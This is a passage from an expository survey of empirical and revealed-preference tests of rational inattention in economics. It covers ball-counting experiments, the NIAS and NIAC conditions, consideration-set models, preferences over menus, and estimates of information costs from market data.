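*Attention and Social Learning* (2026) also reports a new experiment with 993 people recruited online in early 2025. The first 600 guessed whether a grid of 225 balls, always split 115 to 110, had more orange or more purple ones. Half earned $1.25 for each correct guess and were right 69 per cent of the time, while the other half earned 5 cents and were right 63 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose with pay, as NIAC requires, but again only slightly. If everyone has the same Shannon cost and values money in proportion to its amount, multiplying the reward by 25 should multiply the logarithm of the odds of a correct guess by 25, but it rose by a factor of 1.5.

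The other 393 people looked at a grid and made a provisional guess, saw the guess of someone from the first group, and then guessed again for 50 cents. They combined the two sources, which nobody should do under a class of posterior-separable costs. They were about as attentive as the better-paid people in the first group, and they still used the free guess. Among those who had spent at least ten seconds counting, 20 per cent changed their answer when the other person disagreed.

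The same theory implies that people should look at least as carefully when the free guess comes from someone paid less for being right, but subjects spent significantly less time looking. This result is harder to interpret because only 55 per cent of subjects expected the better-paid group to be more accurate. The models assume that people know how reliable their sources are, and that assumption may be wrong rather than the cost function. The subjects who saw guesses from the better-paid group had also earned $1.25 per correct guess themselves in two earlier rounds, which may have made them more diligent.

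### Tasks where effort doesn't help

Balls are easy to count with some effort, but effort may not help in the same way in other tasks. Caplin and colleagues' 2026 reanalysis covers several other tasks.

*Rational Inattention, Competitive Supply, and Psychometrics* (Caplin, Csaba and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which people looked at 24 polygons and judged whether more of them had seven sides or nine. A correct answer added between 1 and 32 percentage points to their chance of winning $10. Pooled accuracy rose from 63 per cent for 1 point to 69 per cent for 16 points, then fell to 68 per cent for 32. Because of declines like this, the reanalysis reports a failure of NIAC, while the original paper reports that the data pass simple tests for the existence of a cost function. The disagreement matters little, since chance could easily produce the final drop (p = 0.21). People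 responded more to the reward when the difference between the two counts was larger, which made the task easier.

Dewan and Neligh (2020) gave 81 people two tasks with rewards from 1 to 100 points. In one they counted between 38 and 42 dots, and in the other they judged whether an angle was 35, 40, 45, 50 or 55 degrees. Pooled choices in the dots task satisfied both NIAS and NIAC, and accuracy rose steeply with the reward. In the angles task the reward made no detectable difference to accuracy (p = 0.54), presumably because looking at an angle for longer doesn't help much.

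The reanalysis also reports a failure of NIAC for the angles, but this is weak evidence against NIAC. If true accuracy is the same at every reward, NIAC holds, yet the estimates for four reward levels will be in the right order only one time in 24. Rejecting NIAC requires evidence that true accuracy falls as the reward rises.

### Do people know what attention costs them?

Someone who consistently overestimates how hard it is to count the balls will look too little, but her choices will still satisfy NIAC because they fit the cost she imagines. To find mistakes of this kind, researchers need independent evidence about the actual cost.

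Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, get such evidence by asking people what they would pay to make a task easier. If a tool raises someone's accuracy by ten percentage points, each extra dollar of reward for a correct answer should make her willing to pay about ten cents more for the tool. In all their experiments, people were willing to pay more when the reward was higher, but the increase was too small. Experience and feedback didn't necessarily correct this. Bronchetti and colleagues suggest that people may be uncertain or systematically wrong about their own costs of attention.

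In a chess game with a clock, thinking longer about one move leaves less time for later ones. Howard (2024), in *A Check for Rational Inattention*, used millions of online moves to estimate this cost and compare it with the benefit of a better move now. Highly skilled players balanced the two at the margin, as a rationally inattentive player should. Less skilled players spent too long on their moves, and players with less time departed further from the optimum. With NIAC alone, a tester could explain the slow players' behaviour by assuming that thinking costs them little, but Howard could estimate the cost of the lost time from their later moves.

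## What can be tested when beliefs, payoffs or states are not observed?

In the ball-counting experiments, the experimenter controlled the states, the prior and the payoffs. A researcher who studies shoppers or judges rarely knows all three. Some tests still work when one is unknown, but they need a different kind of data or a further assumption in its place.

### When tastes or beliefs are unknown

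A utility function that gives every prize the same value satisfies NIAS, as we saw. It also satisfies NIAC, because it makes information worthless. Caplin and Dean rule it out as Caplin and Martin do, by requiring at least one of the NIAS inequalities to be strict.

They then give a record that no combination of utility function, prior and cost of information can explain. In terms of the boxes, suppose one holds a mug and the other a pen. The mug is on the left in state 1 and on the right in state 2. One menu offers only the two boxes, and the other also offers a mug for certain.

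| Menu | Her choice in state 1 | Her choice in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left box, right box, sure mug | Left box (mug) | Right box (mug) |
| Left box, right box | Left box (mug) | Left box (pen) |

From the larger menu she gets the mug in both states, so unless she is indifferent, she must prefer mugs. She could have taken the sure mug without learning the state. Since learning it gained her nothing, it can't have cost her more than staying ignorant. With the smaller menu, learning the state would have got her a mug instead of a pen in state 2, but she didn't learn it.

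If the states are equally likely and we set U(mug) = 1 and U(pen) = 0, she earned 1 from the larger menu and 0.5 from the smaller. If she had learned the state only when she faced the smaller menu, she would have earned 1 from each. In general, this swap raises her total payoff by the probability of state 2 times U(mug) − U(pen). This gain is positive, and so NIAC fails, for any prior that gives state 2 some chance.

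A longer record can satisfy the strictness requirement trivially. Suppose she also once chose an apple over a stone. The tester can say that she strictly prefers apples to stones and is indifferent between mugs and pens, so the whole record passes. One remedy is to require each action she takes to beat every alternative by at least some positive amount ε. The size of ε doesn't matter if the tester can multiply all the utilities by a large number, but every preference now has to be strict. That is too harsh here because the left box and the sure mug give her the same prize in state 1, so she would fail whichever she chose. It is better to require a strict preference only between the prizes that the test is about.

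Leaving the prior free also lets some mistakes pass the test. The player who followed a 70 per cent signal, although the prize was on the left 80 per cent of the time, failed NIAS. If the tester doesn't know her prior, the same choices pass, because following the signal is optimal for any prior probability of left between 30 and 70 per cent. The tester can no longer detect base-rate neglect, but can infer that her prior was in this range if she was choosing optimally.

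If the value of a prize can also depend on the state, the tester can't separate beliefs from tastes. In both NIAS and NIAC, the prior probability of a state multiplies the payoffs in that state. Making a state half as likely and its payoffs twice as large, relative to the other states, therefore doesn't affect whether the data satisfy either condition.

The unknown preferences may also be those of an adviser who chooses what information the decision maker receives. Mensch (2026), in *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion*, asks whether her choices could result from an adviser selecting that information for his own ends. The tester knows her payoffs, the prior and her choices in each state, but not what the adviser wants. An adviser who doesn't care what she does could explain any choices that satisfy NIAS, so Mensch assumes that he reveals information only if he strictly gains from it.

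In Mensch's example, the states are equally likely, and one action is best for the decision maker whenever she puts the chance of state 2 between 20 and 60 per cent. The adviser's signals leave her at 40 per cent three-quarters of the time and at 80 per cent otherwise. We can show in four steps that no adviser who gains from persuasion would do this:

1. The adviser could replace the belief of 40 per cent with 20 per cent a third of the time and 50 per cent the other two-thirds. Her actions in each state would stay the same, so he would be just as well off.
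2. At 50 per cent he has told her nothing, which by assumption is worse for him than his original policy.
3. The other beliefs, 20 and 80 per cent in equal shares, must therefore be better for him than his original policy.
4. Those two beliefs average 50 per cent, so he could have produced them alone.

### When nobody records the state

A researcher may know how often someone takes each action but not in which states, as with the judge who decides on bail. Doval and colleagues work out what a researcher who knows the payoffs can test with these frequencies. Each action is optimal for some range of beliefs. The judge's beliefs when taking each action, weighted by how often the judge takes it, must average to the prior. The test checks whether any beliefs in those ranges can satisfy this condition.

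Suppose the judge's payoffs make it right to jail a defendant only if the risk of reoffending is at least 30 per cent, and the judge jails 40 per cent of defendants. The overall risk is lowest, at 0.4 × 0.3 = 12 per cent, if those in jail have a risk of exactly 30 per cent and the rest have none. It is highest, at 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 58 per cent, if those in jail are certain to reoffend and the rest have a risk of 30 per cent. A judge who thinks that only 10 per cent of defendants would reoffend therefore fails the test, because even if the judge jailed every future reoffender, they would make up only 25 per cent of those in jail.

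A tester who knew the 10 per cent figure but not the judge's payoffs would learn that a judge who is choosing well must be willing to jail people at a risk of 25 per cent or less. The frequencies restrict the prior and the payoffs jointly, so the tester needs outside evidence about one to test the other.

With more states, the same reasoning limits the prior probability of each state. In an example from Doval and colleagues that amounts to looking for a prize in one of three boxes, someone opens each box a third of the time. She opens a box only if she thinks it at least 1/3 likely to hold the prize, so the prior probability that the prize is in that box must be at least 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The prior probabilities for any two boxes also can't differ by more than 1/2.

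Doval and colleagues prove that limits of this kind, on each state's probability and on the average payoff difference between each pair of actions, are enough with up to three states but can miss a contradiction with four. In their example, an action such as investing in a project loses 9, 5 or 1 or gains 5, depending on the state. Suppose 80 per cent of a firm's projects would lose 5, 10 per cent would lose 1 and 10 per cent would gain 5, and the firm invests in half of them. These numbers satisfy all the limits. But even the best possible half, made up of all the projects that would gain 5 or lose 1 and some that would lose 5, would lose money on average, so no information could justify investing in so many.

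These tests detect far fewer violations of utility maximisation than tests with state-dependent data. The player who followed her 70 per cent signal too often opened the left box in 62 per cent of rounds. That frequency is consistent with utility maximisation for any prior between 31 and 81 per cent, so a tester who saw only how often she opened each box would pass her, even knowing that the true prior was 80 per cent.

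*The Core of Bayesian Persuasion* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes a test by Rehbeck that can use frequencies from several menus. Azrieli and Rehbeck (2022) use even less data, only how often people face each menu and how often they choose each option overall. A shop would have such data if it recorded its stock and its total sales but couldn't match the two.

### What an unchosen option can reveal

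People can also seem inconsistent because they overlook some options. Economists call the options that someone notices her consideration set. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* summarises a test that Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay proposed in 2012 for cases where this set isn't observed. They assume that a person picks the best option she notices, and that removing an option she hadn't noticed doesn't change what she notices.

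Suppose a customer orders tea when a café offers tea, coffee and cocoa, but orders coffee the next day, when the cocoa has run out. If she notices every drink on offer, no fixed ranking explains both choices. If she hadn't noticed the cocoa on the first day, removing it wouldn't have changed her order. So she must have noticed it and preferred tea to cocoa. Her choices don't reveal whether she prefers tea or coffee. For example, she may have overlooked the tea on the second day because the cocoa was no longer listed next to it.

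The theory can still fail. Suppose she also orders cocoa from a menu of tea, cocoa and juice, but switches to juice when the tea runs out. By the same reasoning, she noticed the tea and liked the cocoa better, which contradicts her earlier choices.

Under these assumptions, we learn nothing about the preferences of someone whose choices are perfectly consistent. A customer who orders tea whenever it is available may love tea, or tea may be the only drink she notices. With an ordinary revealed preference test, we would conclude from the same choices that tea is her favourite.

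Manzini and Mariotti (2014) make stronger assumptions, which let them infer more from the data. They assume that a person notices each option with a fixed probability, which doesn't depend on the menu or on which other options the person notices. Suppose a customer prefers tea to coffee, and notices tea 60 per cent of the time and coffee 50 per cent of the time.

| Menu | Tea | Coffee | Nothing |
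|---|---|---|---|
| Tea and coffee | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Tea only | 60% | | 40% |
| Coffee only | | 50% | 50% |

Removing the coffee leaves tea's share unchanged, but removing the tea raises coffee's share from 20 to 50 per cent. The tester can infer from this that the customer prefers tea, and can work out how often she notices each drink. The model makes the strong prediction that adding a worse option never changes the share of a better one. Under rational inattention, by contrast, how carefully a customer looks at the coffee could depend on what else the café sells.

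The independence assumption also implies regularity, so it can't explain the café's earlier record, in which tea's share rose from 40 to 50 per cent when cocoa was added to tea and coffee. Cattaneo and co-authors (2020) drop independence. They assume only that removing an option never lowers the probability that a person notices exactly a given set of the remaining options. Removing cocoa therefore can't reduce the share of customers who overlook cocoa and order tea. Since tea's share falls when cocoa is removed, some of the tea drinkers must have noticed the cocoa and preferred tea. The record is therefore consistent with a fixed ranking that puts tea above cocoa.

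These models recover people's preferences despite inattention, but they don't test whether the overlooked options were worth considering. *Time will tell* (2018) recovers preferences from noisy choices by also using data on how long people take to choose.

### Choosing between menus

A tester can also ask people which menu they would like to choose from later. Caplin and Dean note that de Oliveira and co-authors (2017) use such preferences to study a general model of attention. The tester doesn't have to see what people learn or finally choose, because the value someone puts on a menu depends on what she expects to learn and the cost of learning it.

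The agent who could always have a sure 23 and could learn the state at a cost of 3 valued the menu of a and b at 23, and the menu of a, b and c at 29.5. If she says that she would give up the larger menu for a sure 29.5 but no less, the tester can infer that perfect information costs her at least 3, because with it the menu would pay 32.5 on average.

A menu with only one option leaves nothing to decide, so learning has no value and the decision maker's ranking of such menus reflects only her tastes and beliefs. If she is indifferent between a prize she gets in state 1 and a 40 per cent chance of the same prize, her prior for state 1 is 40 per cent.

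Her preferences contradict the model if she would pay to have an option removed, because she could just ignore it. They also contradict it if she would rather gather information before she knows which menu she will face. Suppose a coin toss decides between her two menus. If she sees the result first, she can learn the state only when she gets the larger menu, and she expects (23 + 29.5)/2 = 26.25. If she must decide before the toss whether to learn it, the best she can do is to learn, which gives her (24 + 32.5)/2 − 3 = 25.25.

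Estimating learning costs from how people value menus relies on people correctly foreseeing their own attention. Someone who expects learning to be harder than it is will undervalue large menus, and the tester will overestimate her learning costs.

### Estimates from market data

Economists who study demand usually want to estimate quantities such as how much workers value an extra dollar and what information costs them. Estimating these from market data requires much stronger assumptions than NIAS and NIAC do. Two papers from November 2026 assume Shannon cost, with an unknown price κ per unit of information.

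*Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* uses the share of people who choose an option, such as the share of workers who accept an online task. A worker doesn't know at first how much she would like the task, but she can find out at a cost that depends on how clearly the posting describes it. The researcher sees neither her taste nor what she learns. The method works through reservation wages, the lowest wages at which people would accept:

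1. For each kind of description, the share who accept at each wage gives the distribution of reservation wages. If 30 per cent accept at $4, then 30 per cent have a reservation wage of $4 or less.
2. When learning is free, reservation wages differ only because tastes differ, so their spread shows how much money the differences in taste are worth.
3. When learning is costly, people act less on their own tastes and the reservation wages bunch together. The amount of bunching reveals the cost of information for that kind of description.

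This requires some descriptions that make learning almost costless. Without them, the researcher couldn't tell from these spreads whether people had similar tastes or found information costly. Workers must also know the true distribution of tastes. Tastes must be unrelated to wages and descriptions, and the descriptions must affect only the cost of learning.

The paper applies the method to tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short jobs for pay. At the estimated cost of information, the average probability of taking a task is 2.6 per cent. The model predicts that this would rise to 8.9 per cent if information cost half as much and to 12.9 per cent if it were free. It also predicts that people would respond less to wages if information cost less.

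Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, don't need anyone's information to be almost free, and they allow people's priors to be wrong, but the researcher must observe more. Suppose a shopper knows a fridge's price but has to look up its running costs, and the researcher has data on both. The researcher must also know which facts the shopper had from the start, which she had to learn, and which affect her cost of learning.

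The cost of information comes from comparing cases that differ only in the running costs. The shopper doesn't know these when she decides how carefully to look, so her prior and her plan are the same in each case, and their effects cancel. What remains is

κ = (difference in payoff) / (difference in the logarithm of the odds of buying).

If lower running costs add 1 to the payoff and multiply the odds of buying by 1.65, whose logarithm is 0.5, then κ is 1/0.5 = 2. The researcher can calculate this without knowing the shopper's prior beliefs.

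A buyer's taste for low prices is harder to recover. She sees the price in advance, so a change in price alters both her payoff and what she finds worth learning. The effect on her learning depends on her prior. A researcher who knows her prior can still recover her taste for low prices, even if that prior is mistaken. Otherwise, the researcher must already know part of the effect of price and similar features, and assume that the unknown parts add up. Under those assumptions, the data can also reveal her prior.

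All of this assumes that the researcher observes everything that makes shoppers differ. When some differences are hidden, Kristensen and Zhu can still recover tastes for features people have to learn about. But if the prior is also unknown, they find no general way to recover tastes for features people know from the start, unless the prior is close enough to the truth.

Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, separates two costs that the standard model combines. Someone buying health insurance, for example, has to learn what each plan covers and which health risks she faces. Engh measures the relative cost of the two from how choices between existing plans change when a new plan enters the market without changing how easily people come across the old ones. Suppose the overall odds of choosing plan A over plan B double. The odds among people with any given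 health risk should also double if only health risks are costly to learn about, and should stay the same if only the plans are. An increase in between shows how much each cost matters.

The data can contradict these models too. The average reservation wage has to be the same for every kind of description, and the fridge comparison has to give the same κ whichever running costs the researcher compares. It may not, because in Dean and Neligh's experiment with red balls, the κ that fitted people's choices rose from 7 to 86 as the reward increased. An estimate from one range of payoffs may therefore not hold in another.

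### Comparing the approaches

We can test whether someone chose her information well using either her choices in each state or her preferences between menus. If we know only how often she took each action, we can test only whether some information would justify what she did. The market models assume that people choose their information optimally and use that assumption to measure costs.

| What the tester observes | What the tester must know or assume | What would contradict the theory |
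|---|---|---|
| Choices in each state, with payoffs and prior unknown | She isn't indifferent between the prizes | She learns the state when a sure mug is available, but not when learning would have won her one |
| How often she takes each action | Her payoffs in each state, and her prior | She jails 40% of defendants when only 10% would reoffend and the threshold is 30% |
| Choices before and after an option disappears | Removing an option she overlooked doesn't change what she notices | One switch reveals tea above cocoa, and another cocoa above tea |
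| Preferences between menus | She can foresee what she will learn and what it will cost | She wants to learn before she knows which menu she will face |
| Market shares at different wages | Shannon cost, a correct prior, and some descriptions that make learning almost free | The average reservation wage changes with the description |
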